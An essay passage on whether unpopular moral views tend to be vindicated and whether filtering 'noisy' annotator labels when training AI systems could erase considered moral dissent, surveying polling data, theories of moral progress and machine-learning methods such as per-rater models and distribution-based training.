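A list of views held by small minorities, drawn up before the outcomes were known, helps show how often such views are later accepted. Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors* comes close to such a list. In 2001, polygamy, extramarital affairs and human cloning were each morally acceptable to 7 percent of Americans. Catholic World Report's *Social acceptance of birth control, kids outside of marriage decreases in 2026* (2026) gives Gallup's latest figures for all three.

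| Share who find it acceptable | First poll | 25 years later |
|---|---|---|
| Interracial marriage | 4% (1958) | 43% (1983) |
| Polygamy | 7% (2001) | 19% (2026) |
| Cloning humans | 7% (2001) | 9% (2026) |
| Extramarital affairs | 7% (2001) | 7% (2026) |

Acceptance of polygamy reached 23 percent between 2022 and 2024, then fell. Acceptance of the other two has barely changed. Three cases are too few to calculate a success rate, and 25 years may be too short to judge them, since interracial marriage still lacked majority support after that long. But they show that views with equal support can later gain very different amounts, and that the view in the table that started with the least support gained the most.

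Minorities that object to an accepted practice can grow too. In 2001 almost two thirds of Americans accepted medical testing on animals, and by 2025 a little less than half did.

### Reforms that people came to regret

Some minority moral views gained acceptance and were later rejected. In the early twentieth century, many American scientists, clergy and social reformers supported eugenics, the attempt to improve the population by controlling who had children. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilization law in 1907. Twenty years later, the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one. The dissenter, Justice Pierce Butler, gave no reasons, so nobody knows whether he objected on moral grounds. States eventually sterilized more than 60,000 people in all. Supporters had seen themselves as enlightened opponents of ignorance and sentiment, but the policy is now widely seen as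 a grave injustice.

Solitary confinement also began as a humane reform. Many of the reformers were Philadelphia Quakers, whose community had also helped produce an early protest against slavery. The reformers believed that criminals would repent if left alone to reflect, and that this was kinder than flogging or a crowded jail. Eastern State Penitentiary opened on that plan in 1829. When Charles Dickens visited in 1842, he judged the effect on prisoners' minds to be worse than physical torture. Many people now regard solitary confinement as cruel, and United Nations rules prohibit keeping a prisoner in it for more than 15 days in a row.

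### The same 4 percent

In 1958, 4 percent of poll respondents approved of interracial marriage, and in 2021 the same share disapproved. A single poll could not have shown that the first view was near the start of its rise and the second near the end of its decline. Some answers in both groups were probably careless.

A series of polls shows whether support is rising or falling, and differences between age groups can suggest where it is heading. In 1991, 64 percent of adults under 30 approved, compared with 27 percent of those aged 50 and over, which suggested that approval would keep rising. By 2021, it had risen to 98 percent in the youngest group and 91 percent in the oldest, so disapproval is now most common among older people.

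These clues are far from certain. Gallup found in 2015 that older Americans had moved as far as young ones on several social issues over the previous 15 years, so a gap between generations is not the only source of change. Opinion can also shift suddenly. The share of Americans who find birth control morally acceptable fell from 90 percent in 2025 to 83 percent in 2026, the lowest in the series, according to Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*. In 2025, an observer might well have thought that the small minority against birth control was disappearing.

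Even a perfect forecast would only show which view would become popular. Sterilization laws were spreading in the 1920s, and an observer judging by the trend would have concluded that their critics' views were outdated.

### The dissenters people remember

Lists of vindicated minorities exaggerate how often minorities are right, because people have more reason to remember the ones who won. Suppose that 1,000 unpopular moral views circulate in some century and that 20 of them later gain wide acceptance. Historians write about 18 of the 20, because readers want to know where their own values came from, but about only 10 of the other 980. Those histories would then cover 28 unpopular views, 18 of which won, for an apparent success rate of 64 percent when the true rate is 2 percent.

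Nobody knows how many minority moral views were later accepted and how many were not, partly because there is no complete list of the failed ones and partly because it is hard to decide what counts as one view. The 1688 Germantown petition against slavery shows how views that were later accepted can end up better documented. The petition was lost until 1844, when a Quaker magazine published it. By then, the antislavery movement was large. The petition went missing again until 2005. A petition for a forgotten cause could have survived just as long without anyone publishing it.

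Selection also affects how people remember a single thinker. Bentham is now deservedly known as a pioneer of gay rights, but his defense of infanticide is much less well known. Even in his 1785 essay, he calls the acts he defends "abominations" and asks only that the law stop punishing them. A modern supporter of same-sex marriage agrees with him about punishment but probably shares little of his attitude.

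The historical record also leaves out some early supporters of views that were later accepted. Bentham would be among them if his papers had burned, and other people who kept such opinions to themselves surely are. Accepted views therefore probably had more early supporters than anyone knows, but this does not make the typical unpopular view any more likely to be accepted.

### What it means to be vindicated

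People who call a dissenter vindicated often mean only that most people later agreed. By that standard, supporters of forced sterilization were vindicated in 1927 but no longer are, and supporters of same-sex marriage were somewhat more vindicated in 2022 than in 2026. Later agreement is easy to measure, but it shows only what people believe, and a later majority can be wrong for the same reasons as an earlier one.

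Dissenters have a better claim to vindication if they had the stronger arguments. The Germantown petitioners appealed to a principle that slaveholding Quakers professed, and three meetings in a row failed to explain why it did not apply. It is reasonable to say that the petitioners were already right in 1688 and that nothing in the next 88 years strengthened their case. But somebody has to judge the arguments. Bentham's defense of infanticide is also clear and consistent, yet most readers reject it, either because they see a flaw in it or because they trust their horror of the conclusion more than the reasoning.

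Sometimes the facts settle part of a moral dispute. Eugenicists believed that poverty and crime were largely inherited, and later research undermined the crude theories of heredity behind their laws. Factual corrections are the clearest kind of vindication, because both sides can accept them without agreeing on ethics. But they can also weaken the winning side's case. Bentham accepted Thomas Malthus's prediction that population would always tend to outrun food supply, so he considered it an advantage of non-procreative sex that it added no children. Food production has since grown faster than population, which weakens that argument even though his conclusion has gained support.

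The people whom a practice affects can give evidence about it. Former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano and Frederick Douglass described slavery from experience, and their accounts contradicted owners who claimed that slaves were content. In 1968, 56 percent of Black adults approved of interracial marriage, compared with 17 percent of white adults, so a minority view nationally was already the majority view in the group that the old marriage laws had been designed to exclude.

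Testimony from the people affected by a practice has limits. They disagree with each other (many women, for example, organized against women's suffrage), and someone who has lived under a custom all her life may not object to it. Newborns and animals cannot testify at all, which is one reason disputes about them are hard to resolve.

### Accounts of moral progress

Philosophers who believe in moral progress disagree about what drives it, and so about what minority views contribute.

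In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer attributes the expansion of moral concern mainly to reasoning. He argues that people first cared about relatives and neighbors who could return a favor. But people who have to defend their conduct to the rest of a group can't just say "because it benefits me". They need reasons that others could accept, and nothing limits those reasons to members of the group. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator that carries people farther than they meant to go. The Germantown petition fits this account well, since its signers took a rule that Quakers applied to each other and asked why it shouldn't apply regardless of skin color. However, the account doesn't establish where such reasoning ought to end. Singer has defended ending the lives of some severely disabled newborns, a view that remains deeply unpopular.

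In 1688 the Quaker yearly meeting was presented with arguments against slaveholding but did not ban it. Elizabeth Anderson's lecture *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014) examines the abolition of slavery in Britain and concludes that argument alone seldom moves people who benefit from an injustice, because power biases their thinking. They took the slaves' claims seriously only after petitions, boycotts and slave revolts. Emancipation then served as an experiment that tested predictions about what people would do once freed. Anderson argues that a change in moral belief is likely to be progress if it came about by removing such a bias. Her test is practical because people can often identify a bias without first agreeing on the moral truth. But opponents of a reform will usually claim that its supporters are biased, and eugenicists too believed that they were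 overcoming prejudice.

Philip Kitcher, in *The Ethical Project* (2011), treats ethics as a tool that human groups invented to deal with failures of concern for one another. Progress means that the tool works better, just as a medical treatment can improve without a perfect one to compare it with. In *Moral Progress* (2021), where he discusses slavery, women's opportunities and same-sex love, he proposes that the people a practice affects take part in a discussion where everyone knows the facts and tries to find an outcome all can live with. Under this method, a minority's complaint is a reason to investigate, however few people share it. The method's weakness is that this ideal discussion never takes place, so people have to guess how it would end and may guess in their own favor.

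Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) that moral concern widens or narrows with the conditions people live in. People tend to restrict their concern to their own group when they see outsiders as a source of disease, violence or competition, and can extend it when life is safe and prosperous. This implies that progress is fragile, and that leaders can reverse it by making people feel threatened. Eugenics is a good example, since its supporters described the poor and disabled as a biological danger. The recent fall in support for same-sex marriage is also compatible with the theory, but Gallup's polls do not measure whether opponents feel threatened.

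### Whether every age approves of itself

Skeptics reply that all of this may be self-congratulation. People judge the past by present values, so whatever the present values are, history will seem to have been heading toward them. A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that a society's position on some moral scale, $v_t$, changes each year by a random amount with an average of zero and a variance of $\sigma^2$. For people living in year $n$, the expected squared distance between their own values and those of an earlier year $t$ is

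$$E\left[(v_n-v_t)^2\right]=(n-t)\,\sigma^2.$$

The distance shrinks steadily as $t$ approaches $n$. So on average, historians in any year would see their ancestors getting closer to the right answer, even though nothing guided the changes.

Gallup's *Moral Issues* reports that 80 percent of Americans think the nation's moral values are getting worse, which seems to suggest that people today don't approve of their own age. A skeptic can answer that these people are comparing their neighbors with their own standards, which they still take to be correct.

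A stronger answer is to judge how values changed instead of where they ended up. Anderson and Kitcher ask whether people had more accurate facts and whether they listened to those who were suffering. Random drift would usually fail this test, and so would some changes that most people now approve of. A skeptic can say that a preference for informed and inclusive discussion is just another modern value. That is partly true, but people who rejected the abolitionists' conclusions also wanted accurate facts and a fair hearing when their own interests were at stake, so the winners did not simply make up the standard afterward.

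If the skeptic is right anyway, we cannot use present values to show that the petitioners of 1688 were right. We also cannot use them to show that today's minorities are wrong, so the skeptic's position partly helps dissenters.

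## Whether deleting dissenting labels could hold back moral progress

Suppose a few people hold a correct moral view that most people would eventually accept. The worry that label cleaning could delay its acceptance depends on five premises.

1. Filters remove the labels of small minorities most readily.
2. Some of those labels are considered dissent, which their raters would stand by on reflection.
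3. Some considered dissent is right.
4. A system trained on cleaned data treats the view differently from one trained on the raw data.
5. People rely on such systems enough for the difference to affect what they believe.

Confident learning and loss-based filters usually flag a 4 percent minority before a 40 percent one, although a filter that deletes whole disputed questions removes the 40 percent minority first. Nobody has counted how many flagged labels reflect thoughtful dissent, but careful raters make so few mistakes that some of these labels almost certainly do. If any moral views are right, some dissenters have been right, such as the four Quakers who petitioned against slavery in 1688. The fourth and fifth premises are less secure because each holds only under certain conditions.

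### What changes when the minority is small

In the example with 900 judgments, confident learning deletes the four labels out of 100 that call the disputed practice acceptable. A model that fits the raw labels gives "wrong" a probability of 96 percent, and one that fits the cleaned labels gives it nearly 100 percent. If the system shows users only the likelier answer, they see "wrong" in both cases, so the fourth premise fails for a program that only blocks or allows posts.

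Many language models work in a similar way. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* that these models commonly pick the most probable next word every time instead of sampling from the likely ones, which can entrench the most probable view. Such a model would hide the minority view even if no labels had been deleted from its training data. But if a chatbot gave each verdict as often as its training labels did, and a million people asked about the practice, about 40,000 would hear "acceptable" from the version trained on raw labels, and almost nobody would hear it from the version trained on cleaned labels.

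Cleaning also matters when a system describes disagreement or acts on its own confidence. If asked what people think of the practice, the model trained on raw labels could report that about one person in 25 accepts it, while the model trained on cleaned labels would report that nobody does. If a company sends a case to human reviewers whenever its model's confidence is below 98 percent, the reviewers will see this case only if the model was trained on the raw labels.

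Existing models may represent disagreement badly even without cleaning. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared models' scores for chatbot answers with human ratings. For one version of the language model Llama 3.1, the correlation was 0.43 across all 500 items but only 0.25 across the 60 percent on which raters disagreed most. Ratings of disputed answers are probably harder for any model to predict, which could explain part of the drop. But if a model trained on raw labels has already lost much of the disagreement, cleaning the labels would cause less further loss.

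### When the minority grows

If the minority grows while the rest of the example stays the same, confident learning's default rule deletes all of the minority's labels on the practice until the minority includes 19 of the 100 raters.

| Raters out of 100 who answer "acceptable" | Share in the cleaned data | Majority verdict, raw or cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | Wrong |
| 18 | 0% | Wrong |
| 19 | 19% | Wrong |
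| 49 | 49% | Wrong |
| 51 | 51% | Acceptable |
| 81 | 81% | Acceptable |
| 82 | 100% | Acceptable |

If support for a view rose steadily from 4 to 20 percent in ten years, about as fast as American approval of interracial marriage did after 1958, the cleaned data would show none for about nine years and then a sudden jump to 19 percent.

The majority verdict, however, changes at the same time with or without cleaning, because the filter deletes no labels about the practice while support for the new view is between 19 and 81 percent. Above 81 percent, it starts deleting the labels of people who still hold the old view. The filter therefore favors whichever view is common. If the new majority is mistaken, the filter deletes the labels of the people who still object.

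All of this assumes that the filter's model learns from the new labels. Suppose instead that a developer screens each year's labels with a model trained on the previous year's cleaned data. In the first year, the filter deletes the four dissenting labels, so the next model learns that everyone condemns the practice. The following year, 60 of 100 raters call it acceptable. That model assigns all 60 labels a low probability, so the filter deletes them and the training data still shows unanimous condemnation. The same would happen if 99 raters called the practice acceptable, whether the filter used confident learning or compared each label with the model's top answer.

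This is the most damaging case for the fourth premise, and it is plausible. One of the filters that Yeh and Li compared uses GPT-4o, an already trained model, to judge each preference pair. Such a filter can't account for changes in opinion after the model was trained, unless the developer describes them in the instructions.

### How few labels it takes

A small number of moral training examples can have a large effect on a language model. In *HistoiresMorales*, Leteno, Proskurina and colleagues (2025) translated 12,000 short stories into French, each with a moral and an immoral way to act in the same situation. They trained Mistral, a language model with seven billion parameters, to prefer one kind of action. Training on 84 stories visibly shifted its preferences. After 840, it almost always preferred the chosen kind, whether moral or immoral.

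But those examples all agreed with each other. With a 4 percent minority in a training set of 8,400 stories, 336 would favor one action and 8,064 the other, and the experiment doesn't show how the 336 would affect the model. They might only make it slightly less confident. The result does suggest that a developer could update a model's moral preferences with only a modest number of new labels, provided that a filter doesn't delete them first.

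Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) test the fourth premise more closely in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender. They then trained seven models to give less toxic answers and varied how they handled disagreement among the raters.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
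|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| The first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

The models behaved differently depending on how the minority's ratings were handled, as the fourth premise requires, but the amount of data also differed. Raters disagreed about some 85 percent of the answers, so the strictest rule left little data to train on. Averaging also left only one label per answer, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating, so the minority's ratings seem to have contributed more than extra data. Using the majority's label worked hardly better than using the first rater's.

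These rules combine ratings. Unlike confident learning, none of them searches for improbable labels. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the toxicity and matched expert judgments 85 percent of the time.

### Other ways for dissent to get in

One objection is that before a developer trains a language model on moral judgments, the model has already learned from books, newspapers and online arguments, which include the case for many unpopular views. Deleting four labels doesn't erase that knowledge, so a user who asks for the best defense of the disputed practice will probably still get a good one.

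This objection is convincing about the information a model contains, but less so about the views its output favors. Leteno and colleagues' model also had general knowledge from a large body of text, but 840 stories still determined which kind of action it favored. General text also helps least with a view so new that few people have written about it.

Developers can also collect labels again, but they may not do so often, since most of the moral datasets that Clausen and colleagues surveyed draw on older ones. Keswani and colleagues note that the standard method asks people for their moral preferences only once. In their kidney study, they fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. The longer the time between two sessions, the less the two models agreed, even though the study lasted only about two weeks. Some of that drift was probably noise, so new labels need checking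 too, but a filter could mistake a real change of mind for noise and delete it.

Weidinger and colleagues describe a problem known as value lock-in. Without new data, a model trained on the language of one time and place may preserve the norms of that time and place after people have moved on, and may then make those norms harder to change. They propose continuing to update the model, and cite research in which training on newer text helped models predict language from later years, while making the models larger did not.

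Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, calculated how much slow updating could cost. In their mathematical model, the values that would serve people best change at a speed $v$, and people adapt to the change at a rate $w$. Each person also has an AI assistant, which learns its user's values at a rate $\lambda$ and pulls the user back toward its picture of them with strength $\alpha$. In the long run, a person's values trail the best ones by

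$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

Without an assistant, $\alpha$ is zero and the lag is $v/w$. In the paper's default settings, $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are both 0.1, so the assistant doubles the lag. If the assistant learned a tenth as fast, the lag would be eleven times as large as with no assistant. Deleting a growing minority's labels would have an effect similar to slowing the assistant's learning, at least until the minority was large enough for the filter to keep its labels.

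The comparison works for a chatbot that learns from everyone's labels, but not for the assistants in the paper, which each learn from one user. A dissenter's assistant would pull her toward her own earlier opinions, which may already have been dissenting. The formula also assumes that assistants influence their users' values.

### Whether people take their morals from machines

Skeptics of the fifth premise can point out that social movements helped end slavery and will probably matter more than classifiers. But Weidinger and colleagues argue that movements often work by changing language. Gay activists, for example, reclaimed the slur "queer". A widely used model that still treated the word as a slur could make such changes harder. Weidinger and colleagues made this prediction in 2021, and it concerns the general text a model learns from more than its moral labels.

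There is now direct evidence that chatbots can change moral views. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) set up one chatbot to argue from moral rules and another to argue from consequences. In their first experiment, 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the two, and their judgments moved toward that chatbot's framework. Afterward, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in the weight they gave to rules and by 0.98 in the weight they gave to consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

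*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a similar experiment with 53 people, in which the effect was even larger after two weeks. Each participant discussed some scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments and others with a control chatbot. The control conversations did not change their judgments.

The control condition is important because a chatbot trained on cleaned labels might mention the minority's view less often without arguing against it. The experiments make the fifth premise plausible for a chatbot that gives a confident verdict and defends it, since cleaning makes confident verdicts more likely, but they don't show that leaving a view out changes anyone's mind.

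### Feedback between people and models

Small effects could add up if models and people learn from each other. Weidinger and colleagues describe a loop in which models repeat common norms, people adopt them in their own writing, and that writing becomes training data for later models.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, worked out when such a loop would trap people in a false belief. In their model, an AI and $N-1$ people try to estimate an unknown quantity. The people tell the AI what they believe, and it combines their estimates and announces the result. Each person treats the announcement as independent evidence, although it already includes their own estimate, so they count that estimate twice. The AI then learns from these overconfident beliefs, and the cycle repeats. Let $\lambda_1$ be the AI's trust in each person and $\lambda_2$ each person's trust in the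 AI, where 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. The group is certain to miss the truth if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1.$$

With 100 people, trust of slightly more than 0.1 in each direction exceeds the threshold. At or below the threshold, everyone eventually finds the truth. The proof assumes that people never talk to each other and never notice the double counting. Trust also tends to fall as a group grows, as the researchers acknowledge, so a large population may not be above the threshold.

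They next had a small language model play 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority about four topics from a Reddit debating forum. The authority based its views on theirs. On every topic, the simulated people converged near one end of the range of opinion. This result may reflect how language models play people more than how people behave.

Finally, they examined a year of real conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT. On moral, political and religious subjects, users' messages became less varied over time with GPT-4 but more varied with GPT-3.5. By the main measure, the trend turned downward after all three version changes the researchers could test. But among the most active 1 percent of users, the effect was statistically significant on only two of six measures. Variety of subject matter is also different from variety of opinion, since two people who both ask about abortion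 may disagree about it completely.

Smaller experiments have produced conflicting results. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) arranged participants in a grid where each one read and rewrote their neighbors' statements about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. After eight rounds, the variance of opinion was 0.45 in a network of people and 0.20 in a network of half people and half AI agents, where statements denying the link had disappeared. However, the researchers ran each network only once, and they asked participants for the answer the group would most likely agree with, which encourages convergence.

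*AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) found the opposite in online discussions with 221 participants, though in only nine threads. When AI agents joined in, the average similarity between people's posts fell from 0.40 to about 0.30. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, found no general trend toward uniformity after language models arrived, and vocabulary had become more varied. More varied vocabulary is only weak evidence about moral opinion, since people can express the same view in different words.

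The evidence that chatbots can persuade people is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they narrow the range of opinion. None of these studies compared a model trained on cleaned labels with one trained on raw labels. Even if AI does narrow opinion, label cleaning might account for very little of the narrowing.

### Training on nine centuries of text

A different approach is to look for training methods that keep up with moral change. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022. They used each century's text to train two versions of the language model Llama 3, which stand in for the people of that century. A 5,104-item questionnaire measures each model's values along 19 dimensions, such as how it chooses between conflicting moral rules.

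ProgressGym sets an AI three tasks as the centuries pass. The AI has to keep up with the values of the time in the first task and anticipate later values in the second. The third task simulates the feedback loop in which the AI learns from people and also influences them. The AI's score on this task depends on how close the simulated people's values come to those of later centuries.

The researchers compared retraining the AI on each century's preferences with training it on preferences projected from recent trends. Neither approach was consistently better. On the third task, the best projection scored 38.96, and retraining scored 36.65 or 38.65, depending on the technique. The researchers call these results exploratory. If they hold up, regular retraining on current preferences may do nearly as well as forecasting, which would support the reply that developers can collect labels again.

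According to the researchers, the historical models reflect past values only to a limited extent. One likely reason is that Llama 3 had learned from a great deal of modern text before its historical training. More than 99 percent of the historical documents are in English. Each model is also trained on a whole century of writing, so a protest like the 1688 petition has almost no influence on it. ProgressGym therefore can't show what happens to a minority view before it spreads.

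The second and third tasks reward closeness to whatever values came later, to avoid imposing the researchers' own idea of moral progress. An AI could therefore earn a higher score by leading people toward a later mistake, such as eugenics.

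## Ways to remove mistakes and keep dissent

A filter that has only texts and labels cannot distinguish a mistake from considered dissent. It needs more information, such as a second answer from the same rater, the rater's labels on other items, or the answers of people with a similar background. Without that information, an engineer can still reduce the harm by handling flagged labels more carefully.

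### Asking the rater again

The most direct method is to have raters explain their labels, show them the explanations some weeks later, and remove only the labels they withdraw. Weber-Genzel and colleagues did this with pairs of sentences. Four raters each spent about 26 hours labeling 500 items and explaining their labels, then about 15 hours judging the explanations, for a total of 164 hours, or about 20 minutes per item.

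Most of that time went into the first round, at a little over three minutes per explained label. Raters took about 28 seconds to judge each explanation, and they judged everyone's. If each had checked only their own, the second round would have taken about 15 hours instead of 60. At these speeds, explaining and rechecking 10,000 labels would take about 620 hours, or $12,000 at $20 an hour. Moral stories would cost more because they take longer to read than two sentences.

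A filter can save time by selecting which raters to ask. In the original example with 900 judgments, confident learning flagged 84 labels, of which 80 were careless and four were dissenting. Asking those raters to explain and confirm their labels would take about five hours. If the careless raters notice their mistakes and the dissenters stand by their answers, the engineer removes 80 labels and the split on the disputed practice stays at 96 to 4. If everyone makes a mistake one time in ten in the second round too, about eight careless labels remain, and the chance that at least one dissenter withdraws a label by accident is about one in three.

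Asking raters to review only the labels that look wrong creates a bias, since a rater who guesses why they were asked may back down. Mixing in some unflagged labels would hide the reason. Raters may also defend a label because it is theirs. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) reports that people who mark errors in translations changed their own earlier marks less often than those made by another person or a machine. An engineer can avoid this problem by showing the item again without the old label and comparing the two answers.

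Asking raters again still misses many mistakes. If the filter chooses which labels to recheck, nobody rechecks a mistake that matches the majority, and a rater with a false belief will usually confirm her answer. For many existing datasets, there is also no practical way to reach the original raters. A language model could check explanations in their place, as Zuo and colleagues tried, but even an excellent model could only judge whether an explanation makes sense, not whether the rater would stand by it.

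### A separate model of each rater

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained a network to predict each rater's labels separately. The network uses the same layers to process the text for all raters, but it has a small output layer for each rater, called a head, that learns only from that rater's labels.

If a model has a separate head for each rater, a filter can compare a label with that rater's other labels. Suppose one rater in 25 thinks eating meat is wrong and has labeled it that way in 97 of 100 stories. A filter that pools everyone's labels flags those 97 and accepts the other three. But a head that has learned her pattern gives "wrong" a probability of 0.97, so her usual label has a loss of 0.03 and each of the other three has a loss of 3.5. A filter that uses these losses flags the three instead, which are more likely to be mistakes.

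Adding a head for each rater lengthens training only slightly. On hate-speech posts from Gab labeled by 18 raters, training took 22.3 minutes with heads and 20.5 without them. Training a separate network for each rater took 158.4 minutes. A vote among the heads also predicted the majority label slightly better than an ordinary network did, with an F1 score of 59.5 compared with 57.3.

The main obstacle is that some raters supply too few labels. The Gab raters averaged about 4,800 labels each, but in the GoEmotions collection, six of the 82 raters had fewer than 100 in the training data. With all 82 raters, the network with heads did worse than an ordinary one on four of six emotions. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels, it did better on four of the six, though the differences were small. That improvement came from discarding the views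 of about a third of the raters. The researchers also suggest keeping only the best-performing heads, but warn that choosing heads to match the majority could exclude the raters who disagree with it most.

Recent results confirm that individual raters are hard to predict from little data. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that included a collection of online replies that 506 raters had labeled as ironic or not, with an average of about 190 labels each. Always guessing the most common label was wrong 31.6 percent of the time. Only the winning system did significantly better, with an error rate of 28.9 percent. It gave a language model the rater's earlier labels as examples. Adding facts such as age and gender made almost no difference to that system, though nationality and ethnicity helped another team's.

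Systems did much better on Weber-Genzel and colleagues' sentence pairs, where the same four raters had explained their labels. The best one cut the error rate from 34.5 to 12.4 percent, partly by using the explanations, which can contain clues to the label. The competition tested systems only on raters they had seen in training.

If a model can barely predict a rater, a high loss is weak evidence that she departed from her usual pattern. Even a good model of her habits would flag some labels that she meant. If she changes her mind about meat halfway through the work, her new labels look like slips, and so may her dissent on a single practice unlike anything else she has labeled. The filter would also approve every label from a rater who always clicks the first option, because he is perfectly consistent.

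Heads can also predict dissent that nobody expressed. Every rater who saw the Gab post "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" labeled it hate speech, but only 44 percent of the heads did.

### How strongly to correct

Jinadu and Ding combined separate heads with loss-based correction. Their method estimates the probability $w$ that a label is wrong and minimizes

$$(1-w)\,L_{\text{label}} + \psi\,w\,L_{\text{guess}},$$

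where $L_{\text{label}}$ is the loss on the rater's recorded label and $L_{\text{guess}}$ is the loss measured against the network's own guess. The setting $\psi$ controls how much the guess counts. The researchers intend higher values to pull more dissenting labels toward the majority.

The table shows how much a dissenting label with $w = 0.9$ counts relative to the competing guess, along with the results on the Gab posts.

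| $\psi$ | Weight of the label | Weight of the guess | Label's share of the total | Score against majority labels | Accuracy on individual raters' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 47.9 | 58.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 18% | 50.3 | 63.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.225 | 31% | 48.1 | 59.5% |

Even at the lowest value, the guess counts more than twice as much as the rater's answer. Setting $\psi$ to zero would remove the guess but leave the label at a tenth of its normal weight. The setting can therefore soften the correction, but it cannot restore a label the method wrongly marked as suspicious.

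Jinadu and Ding recommend 0.5, mostly because it gave the best match with majority labels, and they acknowledge having no clear strategy for choosing the value. The last column is a fairer basis for choosing because it counts correct predictions of a dissenter's label. But most of the labels it covers agree with the majority, so a setting could score well while getting the dissenters wrong. The right strength depends on how many dissenting labels are mistakes, which an engineer could estimate by asking a few hundred raters again.

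### One answer per group

Grouping raters reduces the number of labels needed from each person. *NUTMEG* describes a statistical model in which each group has one correct answer per item, which can differ between groups. On each item, a rater either gives the group's answer or picks one at random, with probabilities specific to that rater. The model estimates the groups' answers and each rater's reliability together by finding the values that best explain the recorded labels.

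The main simulation divided 150 raters into a majority of 80 percent and a minority of 20 percent, with five labels on each of 500 items. *NUTMEG*'s estimates of rater reliability correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an earlier model that assumes one correct answer for everybody and can misclassify careful minority raters as careless. *NUTMEG*'s accuracy on the minority's answers dropped by an average of about 4 percent as the share of random answers rose from zero to 25 percent.

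Small groups remain a problem. If a minority makes up 20 percent of raters, five randomly chosen raters will include none of its members about a third of the time, and the model then has to infer that group's answer from other items. In a second simulation, the model reached 92 percent accuracy for a 30 percent minority with five labels per item, but it would have needed more than 15 to do as well for a 10 percent minority. The majority and minority agreed on four fifths of the items, so copying the majority's answer would have been about 80 percent accurate.

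The researchers also grouped real raters by characteristics such as age, race and education. Models trained on *NUTMEG*'s answers were better at predicting how each group would rate a text's politeness than models trained on majority votes or on every label. The models did not differ significantly in predicting offensiveness ratings. The researchers suspect this is because opinions about offensiveness varied mostly within groups.

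This approach loses moral dissent within groups because it treats any departure from the group's answer as an error. Suppose a careful rater disagrees with her group on 10 of 100 yes-or-no questions. A random answer would match the group's about half the time, so the model estimates that she answered roughly 20 questions at random and gives less weight to all 100 of her answers.

The four Quakers who petitioned against slavery in 1688 disagreed with other Quakers. If *NUTMEG* had grouped people by religion, and most Quaker raters had accepted slavery, it would have recorded acceptance as the Quaker answer and treated the four petitioners as unreliable. Smaller groups might have preserved the petitioners' view, but each group's answer would have been estimated from fewer labels.

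Researchers can also group raters by how they label. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, sorted raters who tend to agree into clusters, usually three, and trained a model to predict each cluster's labels. This needs no personal information beyond an anonymous ID for each rater. Across 13 hate-speech datasets in different languages, their best version averaged an F1 score of 73.9, compared with 61.2 for training on majority labels.

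Some of the comparisons are weak. The majority-label model scored 23.5 at classifying posts in Nigerian Pidgin as positive, negative or neutral. A model would score about the same by calling every post negative, so this one had probably failed to learn the task. Belay and colleagues also took a majority vote within each cluster and tested the final predictions against the overall majority, so their scores don't show how well the method preserves minority views. A rater who disagrees with most people about only one practice will probably be in a cluster that outvotes her on it.

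### Keeping the spread of answers

Another option is to train on the share of raters who gave each answer, without deciding which answers are correct. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared this with training on majority labels. They measured how far a model's probabilities $q$ were from the raters' shares $p$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{c} p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}.$$

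The measure is zero when the model's probabilities match the raters' split, and it heavily penalizes a model that almost rules out an answer some raters gave. If raters split 96 to 4 on a practice, a model that gives the minority's answer a probability of 0.1 percent scores 0.11, while one that gives it 10 percent scores 0.025.

Training on shares lowered the divergence by 32 percent on photographs that people found hard to classify, 16 percent on politeness ratings and 13 percent on sentence pairs. (Singh and colleagues give 32 percent as the average, but the figures in their results average about 20.) Accuracy at predicting the majority label rose from 51.8 to 55.3 percent on the sentence pairs and stayed about the same on the other two datasets. None of these tasks involved moral judgments, but the results suggest that keeping the minority's answers need not make a model worse at predicting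 the majority's answers.

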